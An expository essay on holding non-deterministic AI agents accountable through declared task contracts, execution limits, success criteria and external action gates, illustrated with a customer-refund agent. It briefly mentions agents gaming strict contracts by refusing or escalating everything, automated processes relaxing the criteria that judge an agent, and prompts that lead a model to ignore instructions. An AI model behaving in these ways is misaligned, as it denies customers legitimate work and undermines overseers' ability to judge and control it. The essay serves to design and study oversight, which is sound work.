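# Holding non-deterministic AI agents to account: declared expectations, limits on execution and tests of success

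## Why an agent's output varies and what accountability asks of it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, which are software that reads or changes something in the world, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. Businesses use agents to repair code, answer customers and carry out research. Much of software testing and auditing relies on the fact that ordinary software normally does the same thing each time it receives the same input. An agent that receives the same request twice may take different actions and reach a different result, which engineers call non-determinism. One successful test run is therefore weak evidence about the next, and nobody can promise in advance that an agent will act correctly.

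Somebody still has to answer for what the agent does, and the obvious candidate is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts it to work on real tasks. Before the run, the deployer can write a task contract, a statement of what the agent must do, what it may not do, what it may consume and how a reviewer will judge the result. How much the contract can achieve depends on where the variation in the agent's output comes from, because engineers can remove some of it but can do little about the rest.

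### The agent loop

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as a cycle. At round $r$ the system has a state $S_r$, made up of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the outside environment. Software around the model turns part of that state into text and passes it to the model, which produces an output $Y_r$. A parser converts the output into an action $A_r$, such as a database query. The environment returns an observation $O_r$, and the software combines all of this into a new state, $S_{r+1}$.

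The running example is a customer-support agent in a refund dispute, with tools for looking up the customer, checking eligibility, issuing credit and escalating to a human. Given the same message, it may ask a clarifying question on one run, check the account on another and recommend escalation on a third. Each round of a run starts from the state the previous round left, so a small early difference changes the input to every later round. The trace is the ordered log of one run, including its inputs, tool calls, their results and the final output. It provides most of the evidence available to an auditor who reviews the run afterwards.

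### Where the variation enters

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a routine called the decoder uses them to draw the next token, a step known as sampling. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often, while at temperature zero the decoder always takes the most probable token. Sampling does not by itself prevent an output from being repeated, because the draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed, the model, its context, the decoder settings and the numerical environment determines the output.

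Setting the temperature to zero, a simpler way to try to reduce variation, can make an agent worse. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues from public code repositories. In one of their two test set-ups, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, showed no significant difference. The runs still varied at temperature zero because of how the servers do arithmetic.

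The environment varies too. A database gains rows, a web page changes or a connection times out, and fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this. To replay a run, an engineer can feed the agent the tool results from that run instead of live ones, if someone recorded them.

An agent's output can also vary because other people change what it depends on. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured eight models through a commercial service. Within ten weeks the provider had withdrawn four of them, so nobody can now run the study as specified. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stochastic CHAOS* that providers may also put a new version behind an old name without announcing it. A supplier may change a date format or rename a field in the data that a tool returns, and the deployer's own colleagues may revise the refund policy that the software pastes into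 the model's context. Either of these last two changes alters the model's input, even when the customer sends the same message as last month.

### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the explanation of the temperature-zero puzzle that later work builds on. It starts from the fact that computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On an ordinary machine, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

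The order in which a server adds numbers can change with other people's traffic. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch and divides the work among its processors according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers to add. If the row arrives alone, the server splits it between two processors to keep both busy, and the sum becomes (a + b) + (c + d). If it arrives with three other rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right. Each procedure gives the same answer every time, but the two answers can differ in their last digits. The user cannot see or control the server's load, so the result looks random.

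Such a difference usually has no effect, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny shift reverses their order, and the rest of the text follows the new word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the shifts on four models and found them sizeable for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Longer outputs have more places where a reversal can happen. When Thinking Machines Lab asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

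The remedy is to make the order of additions independent of the batch, a property called batch invariance. Three operations inside a language model involve long sums, and each needs its own treatment:

- In normalisation, which rescales a row of numbers, one processor adds up the whole row whatever the load.
- In matrix multiplication, engineers compile a single way of dividing the work and use it for every batch size.
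- In attention, where the model combines information from earlier tokens, they fix the size of the pieces and let their number vary. A stretch of 1,000 entries always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With these changes all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical.

Deterministic output is slower because the server gives up the shortcuts that suit each batch. In the laboratory's own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. The team behind SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74%. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, showed that one user's need for determinism can slow the server for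 everyone. Their server produced 931 tokens a second for eleven ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the eleven required a deterministic answer.

Both groups propose methods with less overhead. Zhao and colleagues pad each batch with dummy entries to a constant size, so that the fast routines always run on the same shape. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text the fast way, recheck it in fixed-size blocks, and roll back to the last matching token when the two results differ. More than half of their requests needed no rollback.

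Engineers have not quite made inference deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call inference deterministic only if, on a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler yield scores that agree to the last bit. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another common serving program. On a Llama model, most configurations passed every comparison. On a Gemma model, all four configurations failed some comparisons in every category, for instance when the server processed a long prompt in chunks or reused stored work from an earlier request. Their own system, which comes with a machine-checked proof, passed all 5,488 of its tests. Such guarantees hold for one installation, and Zhao and colleagues state that theirs does not extend to other hardware or software versions.

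Reproducible inference would let an auditor check an agent's logged decision. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that outsiders cannot audit a huge model by reading it, but can still verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. He is writing about how models are built, but the same reasoning applies to a disputed refund. If the trace holds the exact context, the seed and the tool results, an investigator can rerun the model call and check whether it produces the logged decision. That would expose a doctored log or an undisclosed change of model. It would not show whether the refund was right, and Qin and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a system can satisfy their definition while producing incorrect outputs.

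### How much agents vary, and what stability is worth

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs, ten for every combination of issue, model, temperature and set-up. The share of issues an agent solved in one pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. They compared one pair of temperature-zero runs token by token. The two were identical for 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

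An average score can hide variation in individual results. *MemCode* (2026), on a memory system for agents, reports that the overall score moved by only 0.84 points across six repetitions of a 1,540-question test at temperature zero. That may reassure a deployer who cares about the average, but it would not reassure a customer whose own result changed between runs.

The variation is also uneven across the parts of a run. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. The final wording matched in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Arguments scored 0.52 for deliberately vague requests and 0.72 for clear ones, and the clarity of the request mattered more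 than the choice of model. This gives modest support for writing expectations down. In these tasks, differences in the choice of tools predicted failure, but differences in arguments, which were often matters of spelling or date format, did not.

There is some evidence that agents are more accurate when they behave consistently, but they can also be consistently wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, put 200 questions to four models ten times each and counted an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question. Models were right 82 to 87% of the time when they kept to one or two sequences, and 41 to 65% of the time when they used four or more. But 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors fell on questions where it had behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these errors were correct answers in an unexpected spelling; Mehta puts the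 share at about 30% on the hard questions. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports that an agent answered 64 questions correctly in all ten runs and 23 incorrectly in all ten, so a deterministic server would not have helped with those 23.

An agent can also fail every run of a task while acting differently from run to run. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), clinical agents received identical cases five times. In 38 groups of runs, the agent issued different orders but the pass-or-fail verdict stayed the same. In 36 of those groups, the agent failed all five runs, in different ways. A reviewer who looked only at the verdicts would have missed this variation.

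Repeatability is also limited because it applies only to identical inputs, and customers phrase the same request in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency under identical conditions and robustness to rewording as separate properties. Its example of rewording is "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which are two different inputs even to a deterministic server. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats and 57% of runs with slightly altered prompts. Many of the models in these studies now have successors, so the size of these effects may have changed. Rabanser and colleagues scored 15 models from two years of releases and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy.

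Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that forcing determinism is harmful, because a model defines a range of possible outputs and a tester who sees only one per prompt will miss the rare dangerous ones. This seems right as a criticism of testing practice, but it is a weaker argument against reproducible inference. SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero, where the same input with the same seed gives the same sample. A deployer can therefore test under many seeds to see the range of outputs and still log the seed of each live run so that an investigator can repeat it.

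### Accountability without determinism

Even if engineers could make every run repeatable, the deployer would still have to answer for runs that go wrong. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a standard treatment in political science, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition also implies that the forum needs a standard to judge the conduct by and a record to check the explanation against.

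Under this definition, an actor can be accountable without acting the same way every time. Two competent physicians may order different tests for the same patient, and one physician may decide differently on different days. Hospitals accept this variation, but they require a chart that shows what the physician knew and did, they compare it with the accepted standard of care, and a review board can restrict the physician's practice. Financial auditors may also reach different judgements, and their working papers let a reviewer check whether each judgement had adequate support.

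The comparison with physicians also shows what agents lack. A physician can lose a licence, but an agent has nothing comparable to lose, so a person or an organisation has to bear the consequence; which one is a matter for law. A refund agent also has no body of custom like the standard of care that physicians developed through long practice and training. A mistaken physician sees a limited number of patients, while an agent with a stable error can repeat it for every customer who writes in. Non-determinism adds another difficulty, because a deployer who wants to claim that an agent is dependable needs evidence that it succeeds on every one of several runs. Testers write the probability of this as pass^k.

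Since custom does not supply the standard, the deployer has to declare it before the run. Someone who writes a standard after seeing the result can make it fit any result. The declaration must include an expectation, an execution bound, a success criterion and a checkpoint. For the refund agent, the expectation might be that it settles the dispute under the policy in force on a stated date and pays nothing to an ineligible customer. The execution bound limits what the run may use, such as twenty tool calls, one dollar of computing and no access to other customers' accounts, and software ends or blocks the run at the limit. The success criterion is a condition that someone can check afterwards, such as that the payment equals the amount the policy allows and the trace contains the eligibility lookup. At a checkpoint, the agent must stop until a person approves, corrects or refuses. The declaration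 might require this for any refund above 200 dollars and name the person who decides.

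## How a task contract for an agent is written

Programmers wrote contracts for software long before agents existed. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) explained the idea with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must pay 100 francs and hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures at most 2 metres in each dimension. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. The courier owes nothing if the package is too heavy, but cannot demand anything from the client beyond the listed conditions.

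In a program, the client is the code that calls a routine and the supplier is the routine itself. Meyer's contracts contain three kinds of condition, which the computer can check while the program runs. A precondition must hold when the call begins, and a postcondition must hold when it ends. An invariant must hold before and after every call from outside, but it may be false while a routine is running. Meyer treats every violation as a bug, in the client if a precondition fails and in the supplier if a postcondition fails, so programmers can tell whose code needs fixing.

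### What changes when the component is an agent

Suppose a shop accepts refund requests for 30 days after delivery and lets its agent refund up to 50 dollars per order without approval (the earlier illustration used 200 dollars). Meyer's categories fit this case well enough. "The customer has signed in" is a precondition, "the payment equals the price paid" is a postcondition, and "refunds on one order never total more than 50 dollars without approval" is an invariant.

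Violations are harder to correct in an agent than in an ordinary routine. When a routine breaks its postcondition, a programmer can repeat the call, find the faulty line and correct it. An agent given the same request may break a rule on one run in a thousand, and the programmer has no faulty line to find. The contract also cannot usually specify the exact output, because several outputs may be acceptable for the same request. Putting a rule in the agent's prompt does not enforce it, because the model may fail to follow it.

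Meyer pointed out a further problem. When a program runs several processes at once, a condition can be true when the caller tests it and false by the time the routine acts. Similarly, the refund agent may check an order, find no earlier refund, and then pay one a minute after a human colleague has already done so.

Small error rates also add up over a long conversation. If an agent keeps every rule with probability $q$ at each turn, and the turns are independent, it keeps them all for $T$ turns with probability $q^T$. At 99.9% per turn, the result for 100 turns is

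$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.905,$$

so about one conversation in ten contains a violation. At 99% per turn, only 37% of such conversations are free of violations. Real violations may cluster, in which case more conversations are clean and the bad ones contain several violations each. Either way, a contract that treats every lapse as a breach will condemn a large share of long conversations, including many where the lapse was a clumsy sentence. The author of the contract therefore has to decide which violations the deployer can tolerate.

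### Hard rules, soft rules and recovery

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, builds that decision into the contract, which has six parts:

$$C = (P, I_{hard}, I_{soft}, G_{hard}, G_{soft}, R)$$

$P$ is the set of preconditions on the starting state. The invariants $I$ are conditions on the state of the run, such as "no personal data has leaked", and the governance rules $G$ are conditions on the agent's actions, such as a spending limit. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but a violation of a soft constraint is allowed if the agent repairs it in time. The last part, $R$, assigns corrective actions to soft violations, such as prompting the model again with the names of the rules it broke. If $R$ has no corrective action for a violation, the monitoring software reports a failed recovery and leaves the violation for a person or a supervising program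 to handle.

Bhardwaj then defines what it means for a non-deterministic agent to satisfy such a contract. Published descriptions of this notion, called $(p, \delta, k)$-satisfaction, disagree. The version here comes from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, who restate the original definition and reject a rival one. Let $C_{hard}(t)$ and $C_{soft}(t)$ be the shares of hard and soft constraints that the agent meets at step $t$. Over a session of length $T$ whose preconditions hold at the start, the agent must meet two requirements:

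$$\Pr\big[\,C_{hard}(t) = 1 \text{ for every } t \le T\,\big] \ge p$$

$$\Pr\big[\,\text{whenever } C_{soft}(t) < 1-\delta,\ C_{soft}(t') \ge 1-\delta \text{ for some } t' \in \{t, \dots, \min(t+k, T)\}\,\big] \ge p$$

With probability at least $p$, the agent must commit no hard violation during the session. Also with probability at least $p$, whenever it breaks more than a share $\delta$ of the soft constraints, it must return to within that tolerance in $k$ steps or fewer. The rival version requires the soft score to stay within $\delta$ of 1 at every step, with no time for repair.

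The two definitions can give different verdicts on the same session. If a contract has ten soft rules, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, an agent that breaks three of them at turn 4 and none at turn 5 meets the soft requirement in that session but fails the other version. An auditor who reads that a product "satisfies its contract" needs to know which definition the vendor used.

Under this definition, an agent cannot repair a lapse in its final message, so a serious lapse there counts as a failure. An agent that lapses and recovers on alternate turns can meet the soft requirement indefinitely, so a deployer who finds this unacceptable should also cap the number of lapses. The hard requirement is difficult to meet in long sessions. Bhardwaj suggests $p \ge 0.99$ for safety-critical work, which over 100 independent turns requires about 99.99% compliance per turn.

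Recovery improves the odds for soft rules. If each repair succeeds with probability $r$, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least $1 - T(1-q)(1-r)$. With $q = 0.99$, $T = 100$ and $r = 0.95$, this gives 95%, compared with 37% without recovery. Under the same independence assumptions, the exact probability is $(1-(1-q)(1-r))^T$, which still decays exponentially, but more slowly. Bhardwaj therefore overstates the effect by describing it as turning exponential decay into linear decay. The calculation also assumes that a repair is possible. An agent can apologise for a rude sentence, but the shop may never recover money paid to the wrong person, so payment rules have to be hard.

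Bhardwaj tested the design on seven models acting as financial advisers. Each model ran 30 six-turn sessions with a contract and 30 without. In the contract sessions, the agents had the rules in their prompts and one chance per turn to correct a soft violation. Average compliance with hard rules was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without, and the improvement was statistically significant for two of the seven models. Soft-rule violations were more frequent with the contract, at 6.15 per session compared with 0.10 without.

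The same evaluator scored both groups and replayed the uncontracted sessions afterwards, which does not fit Bhardwaj's explanation that the contract exposed violations that would otherwise have gone unseen. Either the contract made the agents worse at following the soft rules or the scoring differed between the groups. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a written contract to make agents follow soft rules better.

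The design also has no condition that requires the agent to finish the task. Bhardwaj defines the postcondition as the set of final states in which all the invariants hold, so an agent that greeted the customer, paid nothing and stopped could satisfy it.

### Success criteria and limits on the run

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) includes both a test of success and limits on what the agent may consume. Its contract has seven parts, $C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$. Bhardwaj uses some of the same letters with different meanings.

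| Part | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | What the agent receives, with rules for validating and preparing it | A message and a valid order number |
| $O$ | The form and minimum quality of the result | A decision, an amount and a reason |
| $S$ | The tools and skills the agent may use | Order lookup, ledger lookup, payment, escalation |
| $R$ | A budget for each resource | Twenty tool calls and one dollar of computing |
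| $T$ | A start time and a duration | Ten minutes from activation |
| $\Phi$ | Success criteria, each with a weight | Identity checked, amount correct, and so on |
| $\Psi$ | Events that end the run whether or not it has succeeded | A spent budget, a timeout, a cancellation or a fatal error |

The contract also has a lifecycle. It starts as *drafted* and becomes *active* when someone activates it and the resources are available. It ends as *fulfilled* if the success criteria reach their threshold, *violated* if the agent uses up a budget, *expired* if the time runs out, or *terminated* if someone cancels it. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, such limits cut token use by 90%, but the contract's value for accountability depends more on whether its verdicts are sound.

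Ye and Tan's definitions do not guarantee that every contract reaches exactly one final state, although they state that it does. A single final state would give auditors an unambiguous log. In the text, "violated" covers a breach of any limit in $R$ or $T$, and since $T$ contains the duration, a run that takes too long is both violated and expired. Their table of transition conditions restricts "violated" to the budgets in $R$, but a slow final call can still exceed both the token budget and the time limit before the monitor next checks either. The definitions also conflict when consumption equals the limit, because an agent respects a budget if its consumption is less than or equal to the limit, yet the contract becomes violated once consumption is greater than or equal to it. A refund agent that makes exactly twenty calls under a twenty-call limit therefore respects its budget and violates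 its contract.

These overlaps matter to an investigator because a spent budget may point to an agent stuck in a loop, while a timeout may point to a slow payment service. A deployer can resolve them by ranking the final states in advance and logging every condition that was true when the run ended.

The success criterion has a more serious weakness. The contract is fulfilled when

$$\sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\phi_i] \ge \theta,$$

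where $\mathbb{1}[\phi_i]$ is 1 if condition $\phi_i$ holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose the shop gives 2 points for checking the customer's identity, 3 for the correct amount, 3 for respecting the 30-day window and 2 for informing the customer, with a threshold of 8. An agent that pays the correct amount to an impostor within the window, and politely confirms it, scores 8 and fulfils the contract. In general, if the weights add up to $W$, the other conditions can outvote any condition whose weight is at most $W - \theta$. The shop could set the threshold at 10, but then every condition is compulsory and the weights have no function. Weighted scores suit qualities that a deployer is willing to trade against each other, such as brevity and detail in a reply, and an identity check is not one of these.

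### Numbered rules and acceptable outcomes

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, requires every part of the verdict to pass. The method, ABE for short, uses a contract with five parts, $b = (C, I, A, V, G)$:

- $C$ is the context: the caller's authority, the state of the session and the evidence the agent must have.
- $I$ is the request or event that starts the work.
- $A$ is the set of acceptable outcomes. It can include a justified refusal to decide or a referral to a person as well as a completed task.
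- $V$ is the procedure for reaching a verdict. A program checks what code can check, such as permissions and sums, and a language model applies a written rubric to the rest.
- $G$ is the operating envelope, which contains the limits on time, tokens, tool calls and cost, together with absolute security prohibitions.

A run passes $V$ only if it passes both the program's checks and the rubric, so a polite message cannot make up for a missing identity check. The grader (whatever issues the verdict) may also return "indeterminate" when it cannot decide. Song counts this as a failure for rules about safety or withholding a decision. For quality rules, the tester leaves the case out of the pass rate and reports it separately.

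Each rule has a permanent number. If the owner retires R03, no later rule takes that number. Tests, logs and access controls refer to rules by number, so an auditor can follow a line in a log back to the rule in force that day. The contract never refers to the tests, logs or access controls, which means an engineer can rename a tool without rewriting the contract. An automated check confirms that every rule has at least one test scenario and one grader.

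Song confines each contract to one consequential decision, with one trigger, one set of required evidence, one limit of authority and one accountable owner. *Predictable task execution*, from Amazon Web Services, similarly recommends giving each agent a single narrow task, with input and output formats that engineers can test. A narrow task makes it easier to list the acceptable outcomes and to find the cause of a failure.

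An agent can easily pass a strict contract by refusing everything. Song therefore sorts every run into one of five classes: prohibited action, incorrect conclusion, avoidable abstention, appropriate abstention and correct resolution. An agent that sends every refund to a supervisor takes no prohibited actions, but its avoidable abstentions will show that it does no useful work.

There is little evidence for ABE, as Song acknowledges. The study contains no controlled experiment. One of its two case studies tests an ordinary function without a language model, and the other illustrates the method with invented figures. Song's reasons for the all-parts rule don't depend on an experiment, since they concern what a verdict means. It is unknown whether teams that adopt the whole method build more reliable agents.

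### A failed lookup and a verified "no"

The function in Song's first case study divides a demand for electric power between two data centres. In one test, the demand is 600 kilowatts, one site has 400 available, and the record for the other is missing. If the function uses a common programming shortcut that replaces missing values with zero, it reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts even though the second site's capacity is unknown. In another test, the second site's capacity is actually zero, so the same report is correct. A contract therefore has to distinguish explicitly between a missing value and zero.

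ABE gives each required piece of evidence one of four statuses. The status is "resolved" if the lookup returned a value, "empty match" if the lookup worked but found nothing, "lookup error" if the lookup failed, and "stale" if the value is too old. Software must never convert an error or an empty match into a default such as "zero" or "false". If a source is complete enough, the owner may decide that an empty match from it counts as a verified negative.

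A false "no" can lead the refund agent to pay a refund wrongly or refuse a valid one. Before paying, the agent checks the payments ledger for an earlier refund. If the ledger times out and the software records "no earlier refund", the shop may pay twice. If the order database times out and the software records "no such order", the shop turns away a customer with a valid claim. If the ledger is working and shows no earlier refund, that is good evidence that none was made, provided the ledger records every refund at the moment of payment. It is poor evidence if refunds made at the shop counter are not added until overnight.

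*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a refund agent to show how a contract can divide responsibility. The contract assumes that a policy service in the agent's environment supplies valid authorisation, and the agent guarantees that it pays only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the agent has not broken its guarantee. Meyer's courier could decline the parcel in such a case, but a customer waiting for a refund needs some response, so the contract should specify one.

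Song distinguishes three responses that people often confuse. An agent abstains when it withholds a conclusion because evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and tells the customer so. It escalates when it passes the decision to an accountable person, and clarifies when it asks the customer what an ambiguous request means. Logging these responses separately helps the deployer find their causes. Many abstentions suggest an unreliable database, many escalations may mean that the payment limit is too low, and many clarifying questions suggest a confusing request form.

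### The refund agent's contract

The contract below takes its numbered rules and evidence requirements from ABE, its soft rule with a recovery window from Bhardwaj, and its budgets from Ye and Tan. The head of customer service owns the contract, which is at version 1.0.0.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A customer asks for a refund on an item. The contract does not cover exchanges or disputed card charges. |
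| Required evidence | Identity from the sign-in service; item, price and delivery date from the order database; earlier refunds from the payments ledger. The agent reads all of these during the run, and the payment software reads the ledger again just before paying. An empty ledger result counts as "no earlier refund". An empty order result does not count as "no such order". |
| R01: pay | Pay if the customer owns the order, asked no later than day 30 after delivery, has had no refund for the item, and would receive no more than 50 dollars in total refunds on the order. Pay the item's price once, to the original payment method, and tell the customer. |
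| R02: refuse | If the evidence shows that the customer does not own the order, asked after day 30 or has already had the refund, pay nothing and give the reason. |
| R03: identity (hard) | Never pay, or reveal details of an order, before the sign-in service has confirmed the customer's identity. |
| R04: limit (hard) | Never let total refunds on one order pass 50 dollars without approval, whether in one payment or several. |
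| R05: evidence (hard) | Never treat a failed or out-of-date lookup as a "yes" or a "no". |
| R06: ask | If the message could refer to more than one order or item, ask the customer which one. |
| R07: abstain | If required evidence is still missing after one retry, neither pay nor refuse. Tell the customer which check is outstanding and leave the request open. |
| R08: escalate | If an otherwise eligible refund would pass the limit, if records contradict each other or if no other rule fits, stop and send the case to the shift supervisor with the evidence. Pay only what the supervisor approves. |
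| R09: tone (soft) | Write courteously. Correct any lapse within the next two messages. |
| R10: bounds (hard) | Use at most twenty tool calls, one dollar of computing and ten minutes, not counting time spent waiting for a person. Software blocks any step beyond a limit, ends the run and sends the case to the supervisor. |
| Verdict | A program checks R01 to R05, R07, R08 and R10 against the trace and the ledger. A language model judges R06 and R09 by a rubric. The run passes only if it meets every rule that applied. |

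The contract specifies outcomes and leaves most of the steps to the agent. If a customer asks on day 12 for a refund on a 38-dollar kettle, the agent may read the ledger before or after the order database, and either run passes if the customer receives 38 dollars. The order of steps matters only for R03, because checking identity after the payment is too late to protect anyone. For an 80-dollar kettle, the agent must escalate. If the customer first asks on day 41, the agent must refuse, and a refund would fail R02 even if it pleased the customer.

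R04 limits the agent's authority, as distinct from its abilities. An article on high-stakes agents from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the same distinction for a trading agent. The agent has the capability to trade shares, but its responsibility is to trade only highly liquid ones, in orders of up to 50,000 dollars, with losses of at most 2% a day. The article recommends that ordinary software outside the model check each proposed action against such limits, because a cleverly worded message can cause a model to disregard an instruction in its prompt.

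No rule lets the agent act on the basis of its reported confidence. Language models estimate their own uncertainty poorly, and O'Reilly's article treats reported confidence as a useful reason to escalate but never as permission to act. Under R04, an agent that is "99% sure" about an 80-dollar refund still needs the supervisor.

The owner must also decide how reliably the agent has to meet each rule in repeated tests before release.

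### Contracts are always incomplete

The standard objection to all these designs is that nobody can write down every situation in advance. Suppose the manufacturer recalls a heater because it can catch fire, and a customer asks for a refund on day 45. Under R02, the agent must refuse. It does so politely, within budget and with the correct date, and the run passes every check, although almost anyone at the shop would have given the refund. Song concedes that passing all the tests does not rule out a failure that the contract omitted.

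A catch-all rule handles only requests that no other rule fits. R08 sends these to the supervisor, for example when a customer asks for a refund on behalf of a relative who has died. It does not help with the heater, because R02 fits that request but produces the wrong result.

Song's reply is to treat the contract as a versioned document and revise it from production runs. Software compares every live run, including the apparently successful ones, with the scenarios and the rules, and groups the requests that resemble no known scenario so that experts can look at them. What happens next depends on the cause:

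- If a rule and a scenario both covered the case and the agent still failed, engineers repair the agent or its data.
- If a rule covered the case but no scenario did, the testers add a scenario.
- If the rules were silent, ambiguous or wrong, the owner changes the contract.

The heater belongs in the last group. The owner might add R11, "send any request about a recalled product to the supervisor", amend R02 to allow for it, and issue version 1.1.0. The case then goes into the permanent test set, so that a later change to the agent cannot bring the failure back unnoticed. O'Reilly's article similarly advises deployers to change the contract when staff keep overriding the agent for a legitimate reason.

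When a contract is revised, the easiest way to improve a failing agent's score is to relax the rule it fails. Song therefore forbids any automated process that improves the agent from changing the criteria used to judge it, and allows requirements to change only through an authorised review. Version numbers add some protection, because an investigator judges each run by the version in force at the time and can see who approved a later change and when.

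O'Reilly's article lists slower actions, more design and review, and more record-keeping among the drawbacks of this approach, and describes it as excessive for low-risk assistants. Song suggests starting with one contract for one consequential decision and roughly 8 to 20 scenarios.

The reply is sound, but the contract is revised only after the harm. Somebody has to notice that the refusal was wrong, and the trace of the heater case looks like that of any correct refusal. The shop will probably learn of the mistake from a complaint or from someone reading a sample of passed runs. Until then, customers with recalled heaters will be wrongly refused. Meyer's way of assigning fault still helps with their complaints. The trace shows that the agent followed version 1.0.0, so the mistake is in the contract, and the head of customer service, who owns the contract, has to answer for it.

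## What can be guaranteed by checking actions outside the model

The refund contract forbids the agent to refund more than 50 dollars on an order without approval. Writing that rule in the agent's prompt does not enforce it. But to issue a refund, the model has to call the payment tool, and ordinary software carries out the call. A gate is software placed between the model and the tool. It compares each proposed action with the rules and with the log of the run so far, and the action happens only if the gate allows it.

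*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, defines the gate's decision as a function of the tool, the arguments of the call, the state of the run and the policy in force. The gate can allow the call, deny it, or "prompt", which means that a person has to confirm it. A gate that computes this function with ordinary code gives the same answer whenever the call, the state and the policy are the same. If every payment passes through such a gate, the shop can guarantee that none above the limit goes out without approval. The guarantee still holds if the shop replaces the model, because the gate enforces the limit.

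### Three refund requests at the gate

Suppose the shop's gate checks the contract's identity and evidence rules first and the payment limit last. In each case below, the agent has just proposed to pay the price of a kettle.

| Request | What the log contains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 38-dollar kettle, day 12 | The sign-in service confirmed the customer, the order lookup returned the price and delivery date, and the ledger lookup worked and found no earlier refund. | Allow, since 0 + 38 ≤ 50 |
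| The same kettle, but the ledger timed out | Identity and order are in place. The ledger lookup has the status "lookup error". | Deny, since rule R05 bars the agent from treating a failed lookup as a "no" |
| 80-dollar kettle, day 12 | All three lookups succeeded, and the ledger shows no earlier refund. | Prompt, since 0 + 80 > 50 |

After the denial, the gate sends the agent a list of the missing evidence. The agent can retry the ledger once and propose the payment again if the ledger responds. For the 80-dollar kettle, the shift supervisor decides whether to approve the payment. An approval is recorded in the log, and the gate then allows the same payment it had held back.

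The order of the checks matters because a gate that tested the limit first would send the supervisor expensive requests that the shop should refuse anyway. *Agentao* likewise applies some prohibitions before its ordinary rules.

The first two rows propose the same payment and differ only in the log. Wang, Poskitt and Sun's AgentSpec, a forerunner of the systems below, uses rules that combine a triggering event, a condition on the current context and a response such as blocking the call. Newer gates use logics that can express more about the order of events.

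### ContrAgent and open obligations

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents a gate named ContrAgent. Its rules start from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of a single event, such as "the agent calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most 42 dollars". Temporal operators then combine the predicates into statements about a whole run: $G$ means always, $F$ eventually, $X$ at the next action and $U$ until. "Refund only after a policy check" becomes

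$$(\neg\,\text{refund}\ U\ \text{check}) \;\lor\; G\,\neg\,\text{refund}.$$

Either the agent pays no refund until it has made the check, or it never pays one.

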